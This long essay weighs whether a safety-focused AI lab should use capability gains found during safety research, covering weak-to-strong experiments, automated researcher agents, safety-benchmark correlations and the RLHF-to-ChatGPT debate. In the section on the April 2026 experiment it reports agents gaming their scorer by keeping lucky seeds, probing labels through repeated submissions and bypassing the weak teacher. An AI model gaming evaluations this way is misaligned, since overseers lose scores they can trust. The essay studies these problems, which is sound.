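# Whether a safety-focused AI lab should use capability gains from its safety research to stay at the frontier

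## What is a spillover discovery, and what can a lab do with one?

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of its findings also make those systems more capable or cheaper to build. A safety-focused AI company has to decide whether to use such a finding to fund itself and keep up with less careful competitors, or to leave it unused. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a clear example, since it gives safety as a main reason for its existence and also sells models that compete with the best available.

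A 2026 experiment shows how the decision arises. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of AI agents the open safety problem of how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The weak teacher stands in for humans, who may one day have to supervise systems that know more than they do. The agents developed their methods on chat data, where the strong model had to predict which of two answers people preferred. The best method also worked when the researchers applied it to mathematics, where the model had to judge whether a proposed solution was right.

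The purpose was to learn about oversight, but a commercial developer would also want a method that gets better mathematical judgement out of a model without a supply of correct answers, because correct answers cost money to collect. The case has all the parts of the problem, though it is modest. Judging solutions is a narrower skill than producing them, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that the team chose small models so that experiments would run quickly.

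### The terms

A *capability gain* is a change that makes a model better at tasks in general, or that achieves the same performance with less computing power, data or money. The method in the example would be the second kind, because it lets a model reach a given standard with worse labels. *Safety research* is research meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, or to find out how likely they are to cause it. A *spillover discovery* is a capability gain found during safety research. A lab *uses* a spillover when it builds the gain into models that it trains, deploys or sells, whether or not it publishes the method.

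The *frontier* is the level of the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time. A developer's *lead* is how far ahead, in time, its best model is of the next developer's. *Diffusion* is the spread of a discovery to rivals, who may read about it, hire someone who knows it, imitate a product that contains it or work it out themselves. The last route matters for the argument because secrecy cannot prevent it.

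### Why safety and capability research overlap

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into three categories:

- Capabilities research aims to make AI systems better at any sort of task. It includes work on efficiency and on algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.
- Alignment capabilities research develops ways of training models to be more helpful, honest and harmless. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, belongs in this category.
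- Alignment science examines whether models are really aligned, meaning whether they pursue the aims their developers intend, and how far the training methods can be trusted. It includes interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer what happens inside a neural network.

Anthropic wrote that it generally does not publish capabilities research because it does not wish to speed up progress in capabilities. It gave no such rule for alignment capabilities or alignment science. It did describe a steady stream of safety research that it had released for the benefit of the field, so the default was presumably to publish, but it did not say what should happen when alignment work also improves capabilities.

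That gap exists because Anthropic defined its first category by what the research is aimed at, while its reason for secrecy concerns what the research does. In most projects aim and effect coincide, but in a spillover discovery they differ. The weak-teacher method is alignment research because of its aim, but its effect may make it just the sort of thing that Anthropic preferred to keep to itself.

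Better labels would not solve this, because the overlap comes from the work itself. A model that reliably does what its user wants is more useful to that user, whatever its raw ability. An accountant, for example, has little use for an assistant that invents figures in one report out of ten. Teaching a model what people want may require it to understand people better, and that understanding has many other uses. Supervision methods are also training methods, so a technique that helps a model learn more from poor feedback about honesty may well help it learn more from poor feedback about computer code. Even findings from alignment science could help somebody design a better model. Anthropic reported that its interpretability researchers had found a mechanism that seems to drive much of a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

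People have argued most about the middle category. Anthropic acknowledged a long debate over whether RLHF, which also makes money, was "really" safety research. It concluded that it was, because later safety methods depended on RLHF and because showing that alignment work makes models more valuable may persuade other developers to invest in it. Even if that is right, it doesn't settle what a lab should do with the commercial value, since a project's purpose determines only whether it counts as safety research.

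### Five options

A lab can do roughly five things with a spillover discovery. The timings below are judgements, since labs rarely disclose how long their discoveries stayed secret.

| Option | Who gains | How soon rivals are likely to learn of it | Can the lab reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelve it | Nobody directly; less careful rivals gain ground if they find it themselves | Late, unless they rediscover it or someone talks | Yes, but it cannot recover the lost time |
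| Use it only in internal safety work | The lab's safety researchers, who get better models to study and work with | Probably after some months, through staff moves and rumour | Largely, though staff keep the knowledge |
| Build it into products | The lab, its investors and its customers | They see the improvement at release; the method may take months longer | In part: it can withdraw a model but not its competitors' reaction |
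| Share it with selected outsiders | The recipients, and anyone who relies on their work | It depends on the least discreet recipient | No, though the circle may stay small |
| Publish it | Everyone, including academics and careless developers | At once | No |

Buck gives some evidence on the timings in *How useful is the information you get*, a May 2026 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI kept o1, an early model that reasons step by step before it answers, secret for about ten months. Staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which tell a developer how to balance the size of a model against the amount of training data, before DeepMind published them. Buck thinks that AI companies now hold few big technical secrets, and points out that models anyone can download are not far behind the closed ones. But Buck also notes that the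 makers of the downloadable models have probably trained them on the outputs of closed models, a practice known as distillation. A rival that does this gets part of the benefit of a discovery without learning the method, so the gap in methods may be wider than the gap in performance.

These were major discoveries that their owners had strong reasons to protect. A minor improvement to a training procedure might leak sooner because nobody guards it, or later because nobody outside the lab notices it. A lab also often cannot tell what its competitors have already discovered. Buck had heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies knew about the training technique behind o1. A lab that makes the same mistake about a spillover will conclude that using it changes nothing, even though no competitor has it.

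The options are also hard to keep separate, and internal use is the hardest to stick to. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and at first prioritized safety research over public release. It began to deploy the model once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed. So a lab can hold something back for research and later change its mind when circumstances change. A less obvious problem is that if safety researchers work with an improved model, engineers in the same building will want to use it to write code for the next product. At that point, keeping safety work separate from everything else depends mostly on internal discipline.

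A lab could share the method with selected outsiders, such as university researchers, a government body or another lab's safety team. This suits findings that others need to check or that protect against a danger all developers face. A lab worried about credit can deposit a time-stamped record in a private archive to establish that it made the discovery first, without publishing it. Publication brings much wider scrutiny, but the lab gives up all control of the method. Anthropic published the weak-teacher experiment and released its code and datasets. It also made the software behind a later study of automated safety research freely available so that others could use it to align their own models.

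### The two positions

People who favor using spillovers argue that safety researchers need access to the most capable models, because the worst problems may appear only there. A lab that falls far behind loses that access, along with revenue, staff and influence on policy. They also argue that most capability gains soon reach competitors whatever the discoverer does, so a careful lab that leaves one unused gives the world very little extra time and loses ground to developers who will use every gain they find. Anthropic made a version of this argument in 2023, writing that it must make every effort to prevent safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that it could not let excessive caution confine the most safety-conscious researchers to systems far behind the frontier.

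The opposing case is that every gain built into a frontier model advances the frontier, and other developers respond by copying it and taking less care. Safety work may be especially likely to have this effect because it removes the everyday failures that put customers off but may leave the rarer ones that could cause a catastrophe. A dangerous system would then reach the market sooner. A lab that depends on such gains will come to prefer research that produces them, and it will be most tempted to break its promises to stop when keeping them would require a large sacrifice.

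Remmelt (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, listed the entanglement of safety with capabilities, and commercialisation, among four reasons why safety researchers should not work at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic at all. The case against spillovers does not require that conclusion, since one can want safety researchers at these labs and still want some of their findings to go unused. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a note on the company's 2023 essay, objected that the essay never discusses how other labs would react to what Anthropic does, or the incentives of founders, funders and employees, all of whom stand to gain from acceleration. This seems a fair criticism of the essay, but it does not show that those incentives prevail over safety.

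The two camps share more than the tone of the dispute suggests. Anthropic itself wrote that it might prefer AI progress to be slower. They divide mainly over matters of fact:

- Does good safety research need frontier models? If researchers can learn most of what they need from smaller or older ones, the main reason for keeping pace disappears.
- What do rivals do in response? If they would have made the same discovery a few weeks later, using it costs little. If a strong release leads them to spend more and test less, the damage could be much larger than the gain itself.
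- What happens to the research programme? Revenue can pay for safety work that no customer would fund, and it can also draw researchers towards whatever improves the product.
- Will the lab keep its promises? A lab that uses spillovers asks for trust now in exchange for restraint later, when it will have more investors to answer to. A lab that declines has a problem of its own, since outsiders cannot easily verify that it has shelved something.

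How much each answer matters depends on how hard alignment is, which nobody knows. Anthropic has described scenarios ranging from one in which existing techniques are largely sufficient to one in which alignment can't be solved and the right course is not to build very advanced AI. If alignment is fairly easy, a somewhat faster race does limited harm. If it can't be solved, money and a place at the frontier are worth having only if the lab uses them to prove the danger and help stop development.

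### Why automation makes the choice more frequent

Until recently, a spillover discovery required a human researcher, and there are few human safety researchers. The agents in the weak-teacher experiment cost about $22 an hour each, including computing, and Wen and colleagues point out that a lab could in principle run thousands of them in parallel. Cheaper search leads to more findings of every kind, including spillovers.

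The type of task also makes spillover discoveries more likely. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) describes "number-go-up" tasks, which have numerical results that anyone can check, as the best suited to delegation, and notes that labs are automating capabilities research the same way. An agent told to raise a score will try whatever raises it, and general improvements to training often do. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents devise training methods that improve several safety scores at once while largely preserving general ability. A lab that measures general ability to make sure it hasn't fallen will also notice any gains.

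Labs are meanwhile investing more in safety work, and their agents are becoming more capable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that documented staff time on safety and alignment grew by 77 per cent between January and September 2026. It also estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October. Competitors have similar agents and many of the same benchmarks, so they should also rediscover findings independently sooner, which weakens the case for shelving any single finding.

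A research director who sees one spillover a year has time to weigh it on its merits and ask who else might have it. If agents produce several a week, no one will have time to do this, and staff will handle most of the findings according to the lab's existing rules and habits. If the lab has no rule for the middle category, the first team to find a use for a result will in practice decide what happens to it.

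## How does safety research produce capability gains, and how large are they?

A lab needs a policy on capability gains from safety research only if those gains are numerous and valuable enough to affect its position. The documented cases come from work to build better training signals, draw out abilities a model already has, study a model's internals and test its behaviour. The largest measured gain was close to the gain from training on perfect labels, but only on a pair of small models. Researchers detected no gain when they tried a method from the same study on a commercial model. Some safety training makes a model slightly worse at other things.

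### Better training signals

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgments of which answers are better. These people are expensive to employ and can't reliably judge work they don't understand. Safety researchers want a better training signal because a model trained on a poor one may learn to give answers its judges rate highly instead of doing what they want. Developers who only want a more capable model have just as much reason to look for a better signal.

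Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) is an early case. The company wrote its values for the model into an explicit "constitution" and used AI feedback instead of large-scale human feedback to train the model to be harmless. The spillover to capabilities is mainly a saving in labour, since developers can use AI feedback to train for other qualities too. The saving was only partial because, as Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the method still starts with a phase of RLHF.

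In step-by-step supervision, the judge marks each step of a model's work, not only the final answer. Suppose a model makes a mistake in the fourth line of a ten-line algebra solution, and a later mistake happens to cancel it. Judging only the final answer would reward the whole attempt, whereas marking each line penalizes both mistakes. This helps an overseer catch a model that gets good-looking results by bad means. It also shows the model where it went wrong, which should make it better at algebra.

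"Scalable oversight" originally meant the problem of supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) observed that researchers increasingly used the term for feedback on reasoning steps and for work to raise mathematics scores, and concluded that capability work had acquired a safety label. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if a single technique really served both safety and capabilities. The paper did not measure how much capability the technique adds.

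Sometimes the safety goal and the product are almost the same. In a 2022 project on scalable oversight, Anthropic reported early results in which a language model improved people's performance at a task. This suggests that people could use AI to supervise other AI, and an assistant that improves people's performance is also worth paying for.

### Drawing out what a model already knows

A language model picks up a great deal from its initial training that it does not show when someone asks it a question. Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, wanted to know whether a weak supervisor could bring out that hidden knowledge in a much stronger model. Their procedure has three steps:

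1. Train a small model on correct answers, measure how well it does, and have it label new examples. It will get some of them wrong.
2. Train a large model on those imperfect labels and measure how well it does.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its performance is the ceiling.

They then calculated the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, writes as:

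PGR = (weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) / (strong ceiling performance − weak performance)

If the small model gets 60 per cent of the answers right, the ceiling is 80 per cent and the large model reaches 75 per cent with the small model's labels, then PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.75. A score of 0 means the large model did no better than the small one, and a score of 1 means the small model's labels worked as well as correct ones.

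On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. It recovered nearly 80 per cent when the researchers added a term to the training objective that rewarded it for being confident in its own predictions. Results were much poorer for predicting which chat answers people prefer, and no method worked in every setting. Burns and colleagues called their methods proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them.

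PGR counts as a safety measure because the weak teacher stands in for human supervisors, but its formula contains only performance scores, with no measure of honesty, obedience or harm. For a given pair of models, PGR rises only when the student gets more answers right. Burns and colleagues describe the ceiling as the strong model "applying its full capabilities to the task". A developer with unlabelled data could therefore read PGR as the share of the benefit of correct labels that it can get without paying for them.

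A model that performs better for the same money fits the definition of a capability gain, even if the knowledge was in the model all along, because customers can only use what a model actually does. But the gain is limited, since a PGR of 1 gives the developer at most the model that correct labels would have produced. Where correct labels are cheap, the method saves only their price. It could be worth far more on tasks where nobody can check the answers, but the gain would be hard to verify there because nobody can measure the ceiling either.

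Other researchers have tried to do without the teacher. In June 2025 Anthropic introduced an algorithm that elicits skills from a pretrained model without human labels, and in March 2026 it published a stress test of such techniques on more realistic datasets. This work is motivated by safety, because human labels may be wrong on hard questions, and again by the commercial benefit of spending less on labels.

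### The automated experiment of April 2026

The weak-teacher experiment by Wen and colleagues gives the best numbers on this route. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked in separate sandboxes, from which the researchers had removed the correct labels. The agents shared their code, posted findings on a forum, and sent predictions to a remote server that returned a PGR. The teacher was an open-weight Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was one with four billion.

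Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, including a form of elicitation without labels. Their best PGR on chat preferences was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, or 800 agent-hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000. They did best when each started from a different vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas, though Anthropic reports that they still scored almost three times as high as the researchers.

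One of the agents' methods shows how a student can learn from an unreliable teacher. The method prompts the untrained student with several wordings of each example, and records how firm the student's prediction is and whether it agrees with the teacher's label. From this it estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong on examples of that sort, and calculates a probability for each label. The student trains on these probabilities, and the method then repeats the calculation using the student's improved predictions. This achieved a PGR of 0.78.

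The score of 0.97 somewhat overstates the agents' performance, because they could submit as many predictions as they liked and so were in effect choosing their methods on the test data. Some trained the same model with many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best. Others changed one prediction at a time and worked out the correct label from whether the score rose. The comparison with people is also uneven, because two researchers spent a week on known methods, while nine agents could invent new ones.

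The transfer tests are more informative about spillovers. Wen and colleagues applied two methods from chat data to mathematics and coding, retuning only the settings. Anthropic reports that the best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where it was still about double the human baseline. The other method achieved 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on coding. It relied heavily on the student's first guesses, which were much weaker on code.

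Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using its production training system. The task was to predict which chat answers people find more helpful. The best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not draw out the model's opinions well enough, because they asked only for an immediate choice between A and B without letting it reason first. Anthropic describes the tested method in its summary as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the relabelling procedure with a PGR of 0.78, so the highest-scoring method may never have had a production trial.

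On this evidence, the safety research produced a large capability gain in laboratory experiments but no commercial benefit yet. A lab could run the same search on larger models, and Wen and colleagues expect that ideas found that way might work better than ideas carried over from small models. That search would cost more than $18,000, because each training run would take longer than on the small models, where it took less than two hours.

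The agents' cheating also shows that an agent pursuing a safety score can produce something that has some value for capability but none for safety. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the student to choose it. Another wrote and ran tests on the code that the student was supposed to judge. Anthropic disqualified these entries because they bypass the teacher, which defeats the purpose of an oversight experiment. But a developer who only needed correct labels could use either method.

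### A case from model internals

Another of the agents' methods used interpretability to search the student's internal activations for a pattern that distinguishes the better answer from the worse one. This required no labels, because the student's verdict should flip when the two answers swap places. The method then gave more weight to training examples on which this internal signal agreed with the teacher. The PGR was 0.93, but the method also included a search over the student's parameters and an average over 16 training runs, so the result can't be attributed to interpretability alone.

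### Tests that become training targets

A safety test produces a score that developers can train a model to raise. Which other abilities improve depends on what the test rewards.

GPQA tests knowledge and reasoning with very hard graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It was meant to allow realistic experiments on how human experts can get the truth from AI systems that know more than they do. By 2026, safety researchers were using it to check whether their methods had made models less capable. Because its questions are hard and its answers reliable, it is also useful to anyone trying to improve a model's exam performance.

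The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues used tests of behaviour instead. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tackled ten alignment failures one at a time. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs), jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to help with something harmful) and hallucination. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The agents tried to raise three to five public benchmarks per failure, and the score for each benchmark was the share of the distance to perfection that the method covered:

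closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method scored zero if even one benchmark did not improve. The formula resembles PGR, but its ceiling is perfect behaviour on a safety test rather than everything the model knows.

The agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary, and for all ten failures the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. To protect general ability, Chen and colleagues tested every trained model on 300 general-knowledge questions (MMLU), 200 school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and 200 prompts with checkable instructions (IFEval). They disqualified a method if its 95 per cent confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. This check could only rule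 out methods that reduced general ability, so a method that made the model much more capable would have passed.

The check is also loose. With 200 prompts and a score of around 70 per cent, the confidence interval extends a little over 6 points either way, so two intervals stop overlapping only after a drop of nearly 13 points. Chen and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 11 to 13 points and write that the check rules out a collapse but does not establish that capability is unchanged.

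The results for the ten reported methods were as follows:

| Test | What it measures | Result across the ten failures |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | Flat or higher on eight |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | Flat or higher on seven; down 10 points for reward hacking and 5 for social bias |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | Down on all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them |

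None of the falls in instruction-following was large enough on its own to fail the check, but all ten runs showed one. If rises and falls were equally likely, that would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. This figure overstates the evidence, because the runs used the same prompts and only five different models, but a real loss still seems the best explanation. Following instructions is one of the things customers pay for.

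Human researchers had the same trouble. Twenty-eight of them submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and for three of those failures no idea both passed the capability check and improved the safety score. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes another automated system for fixing unsafe behaviour and reports a similar pattern. The system cut a small Qwen model's sycophancy rate from 68 to 42 per cent on an outside benchmark. The model's score went from 52.9 to 52.4 on a harder version of MMLU and from 31.5 to 33.5 on GPQA, both changes well within the margin of error.

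When Zhang and colleagues used the same training settings on a Llama model with a random mix of data, its score on the harder MMLU fell from 46 to 12 per cent. Their agent preserved the model's capability by devoting 85 per cent of the training budget to ordinary data, but this left 15 per cent for the safety problem and made the safety improvement much smaller.

So safety gains need not bring capability gains. The contrast with April makes sense because the April agents earned points when the student got more answers right, while the August agents earned them when a model behaved better.

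The August study did produce one result with an obvious commercial use. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of about 2,400 training examples that closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. Anthropic describes this as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. The comparison is generous to Sonnet 5, because it was optimizing for the same kind of audit that supplied the final score, and the result was still somewhat worse. But if the saving holds up, a lab could spend less time and money on safety training and use them for something else.

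### How closely safety scores track general ability

We can learn little about the field as a whole from experiments on single methods. In 2024 Ren and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on about a dozen capability benchmarks, standardized them, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that explains the most variation between models. This combination explained about 70 per cent of the variation, and they used it to give each model a "capabilities score".

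Next they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 per cent means the same order, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to be less safe. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. Some of the results were:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities score |
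|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, for oversight experiments | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, for oversight experiments | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
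| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Benchmarks of what a model knows or understands rank highest, and benchmarks of how it tends to behave rank lowest. Ren and colleagues suggested this distinction but warned against relying on it without measurement. The correlation also depends on the scoring rule. When they tested calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, one measure had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with accuracy across language models and the other only 20.1 per cent.

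They warned of "safetywashing", in which a company can train a bigger model and advertise the rise in its safety scores as progress on safety. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on such scores, but it is the reverse of a spillover. The correlations show that more capable models score higher on many safety tests, not that research aimed at those tests makes models more capable. The study is most useful as a guide to where spillovers are likely, since raising a score that depends mostly on general ability will often mean raising general ability.

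The 2024 models are now old, but later work supports much of the picture. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others in their own category. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlations with capability were negative, so more capable models tended to do worse. The results held for models from before and after October 2024.

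Desai and colleagues also tested whether one shared ability predicts a model's individual answers on two benchmarks as well as two separate abilities do. They measured prediction accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Allowing separate abilities improved accuracy by only 0.012 for pairs of capability benchmarks. The improvement was the same for an ethics benchmark paired with a capability benchmark, so the ethics tests looked much like additional capability tests. The improvement was 0.062 for tests of refusing harmful requests paired with tests of not refusing harmless ones, and these do seem to measure different things.

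One of their examples, the social bias test BBQ, shows how a safety score can mislead. Some of its questions can't be answered from the text, such as whether the man or the woman is strong when the two go to the gym together. A biased model may pick the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their scores on reasoning benchmarks than with their scores on other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model. A lab that trained a model to do better on BBQ might be teaching it to read more carefully.

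The evidence is less clear for agents, which act on their own as well as answering questions. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared general knowledge with several kinds of behaviour in up to 22 models. Knowledge had a correlation of +0.60 with success at customer-service tasks and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, though the latter weakened to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the group to 40 models. The correlation between knowledge and resistance to jailbreaks was close to zero at first and +0.34 in the larger group. These are small samples with one run per model, and the differences between the groups could be chance.

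Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on which company built them. They do not claim to know why. The finding is consistent with the August experiments, in which the training method greatly changed a model's behaviour but had very little effect on its knowledge.

### The missing count

No published data series appears to track how often safety projects yield capability gains that a lab can use. The benchmark studies compare finished models, and the automated experiments cover a few problems chosen because they are easy to score. Neither gives a rate for safety research in general. Companies could calculate one from their own records, but a lab that finds something commercially valuable has reason not to announce it. The known cases may therefore leave out the most valuable spillovers. They may also exaggerate how common spillovers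 are, because researchers rarely report that a safety project had no effect on capability.

A useful count would include every safety project a lab started, including the failures. Researchers would test general ability before and after each project, record gains as well as losses, and try the promising methods on production models, since the April result disappeared at that stage. Part of the data already exists, because Chen and colleagues' agents proposed 1,601 methods and the evaluator ran all three capability tests on every submitted model. Someone could count how often capability scores rose in those results.

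Such a count would miss most of the commercially important gains, because tests of 200 or 300 questions can't reliably detect a gain of one or two points. For a model that gets about 70 per cent of the answers right, detecting a one-point change takes roughly 16,000 questions, or fewer if the analyst compares the two models question by question. The full MMLU test has 14,042 questions.

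## What happened when RLHF went into commercial products?

Since nobody has counted the spillovers from safety research, much of the argument rests on the history of one method, RLHF. It began as safety research in 2017, and five years later OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, one of RLHF's main inventors, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, have argued in public about how much harm this did. Their estimates differ by a matter of weeks, mostly because they made different assumptions that neither could check.

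### How the method works and why safety researchers wanted it

RLHF has three steps:

1. People compare two or more outputs from a model and choose the best.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices.
3. They train the first model by reinforcement learning to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model makes the method affordable, because it can score millions of outputs after people have compared a few thousand. It gives each output a score r, and the scores imply a probability that a person will prefer output A to output B:

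P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A and B have equal scores, the chance that a person chooses A is 50 per cent. If A scores one point more, the chance is about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested RLHF on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one closer to what they wanted. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task whose scoring formula is hard to write by hand.

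The safety motive was explicit. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) warned that using a simple stand-in for a complex goal can lead to dangerous behaviour. A cleaning robot rewarded when a table looks clean to its camera might do well by moving the camera. In the longer term, Christiano also wanted to work on debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and on other schemes that help people evaluate work too hard for them to judge alone. All of these involve training on expensive human judgments. Most researchers he talked to before 2017 thought this was impractical, and RLHF was meant to show that it could be done.

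The next step was language, since people express much of what they value in words. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, added a penalty to the reward:

R = r − β log(π / ρ)

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an output, ρ is the probability that the original model assigned to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty stops the model from drifting into strange text for which the reward model's scores are unreliable. After training on 5,000 human comparisons, the model wrote continuations in a requested style, and people preferred them to the original model's continuations 86 per cent of the time.

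In the same study, a model trained to summarize articles learned to copy whole sentences, and the labelers preferred its summaries even to the human-written reference ones. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were using copying as a quick sign of accuracy, so this shortcut may explain part of the model's success.

### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

Some members of Christiano's team then began applying the method to OpenAI's products. This led to InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers for the model to imitate and then ranked its outputs to train a reward model.

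The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. InstructGPT's answers also contained made-up information about half as often as GPT-3's on tasks where the answer should have come only from the text supplied. The reinforcement learning run for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

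This was a clear capability gain, and Ouyang and colleagues themselves concluded that, for its customers' tasks, OpenAI would get more for its money from alignment than from training larger models. But the gain was in what people preferred, not in knowledge. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on several standard language tests, though mixing some of the original training data back in recovered most of the loss. It was also still unsafe in some ways, since it usually followed harmful instructions and produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when asked for it.

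ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI said at launch that it had trained the model using the same methods as InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data. Anyone could converse with the model for free.

By then researchers no longer agreed on whether RLHF was safety or capabilities research. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023), a review that sorted papers on human feedback by motive, put the 2019 study by Ziegler and colleagues among those that aimed to improve capabilities. Ziegler and colleagues had presented the study as a step towards making reinforcement learning both practical and safe.

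### Christiano's defence

Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to return to theoretical research. In early 2023, after ChatGPT had become a worldwide success, he published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, which defended his earlier work with three main claims.

He thought RLHF mattered little to profits at the time, because imitation learning, in which a model copies good answers, worked nearly as well, and developers had other ways to fix obvious faults. He believed ChatGPT became popular because it was a conversational assistant that was easy to access, and because the public had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He thought training on good dialogues alone would have had a very similar effect.

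He also thought others would have developed RLHF once it was worth money, and there is some evidence for this. Christiano and colleagues cited a long line of work on learning from human ratings, going back to 2011 and before, and Christiano told TIME that people had been working on the problem, particularly in robotics. DeepMind (2017) described the first project as part of an ongoing collaboration with OpenAI, so a second lab had the method from the start. In 2019, another group independently trained a summarizer on human evaluations while Ziegler and colleagues were doing the same.

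The third claim was that later alignment methods needed RLHF. Debate and similar schemes use the same techniques, and Christiano thought it was hard to interest people in the deeper failures of a method that no one had built. Later work supports the point about shared techniques. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) replaced most of the human ratings with an AI grader that checks answers against written rules, and fed its scores into the same kind of reinforcement learning. On a measure that penalizes both unsafe answers and needless refusals, this method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for training on human feedback.

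Christiano objected more generally to holding such work back. Keeping AI unhelpful to slow its progress reminded him of opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters turn against them. He expected any delay to be partly undone later, because people would underestimate the technology for longer and then invest in a rush. He would rather the training run for a transformative system cost $10 billion than cost $1 billion and leave developers room to scale up suddenly.

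The second and third claims are in tension. If others would soon have built RLHF, Christiano's team brought the benefits and the harm forward by the same short time. Habryka remembered defenders of RLHF telling him that the work probably would not happen without them. Christiano answered that he had always expected somebody to do it, and that an early start was still useful because researchers could begin work on the next methods. He conceded, however, that most of those methods had not worked well on models of GPT-3's size. They needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected before they became interesting, so safety researchers could have worked on something else while they waited for others to build RLHF.

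### Habryka's reply

Habryka answered in the comments that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that it removed a bottleneck to commercialization. Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their makers by saying offensive things. He thought RLHF gave developers more control over this than they could easily have got by writing example dialogues. ChatGPT then set off a race between Google and Microsoft, which he considered less careful than the existing AI labs.

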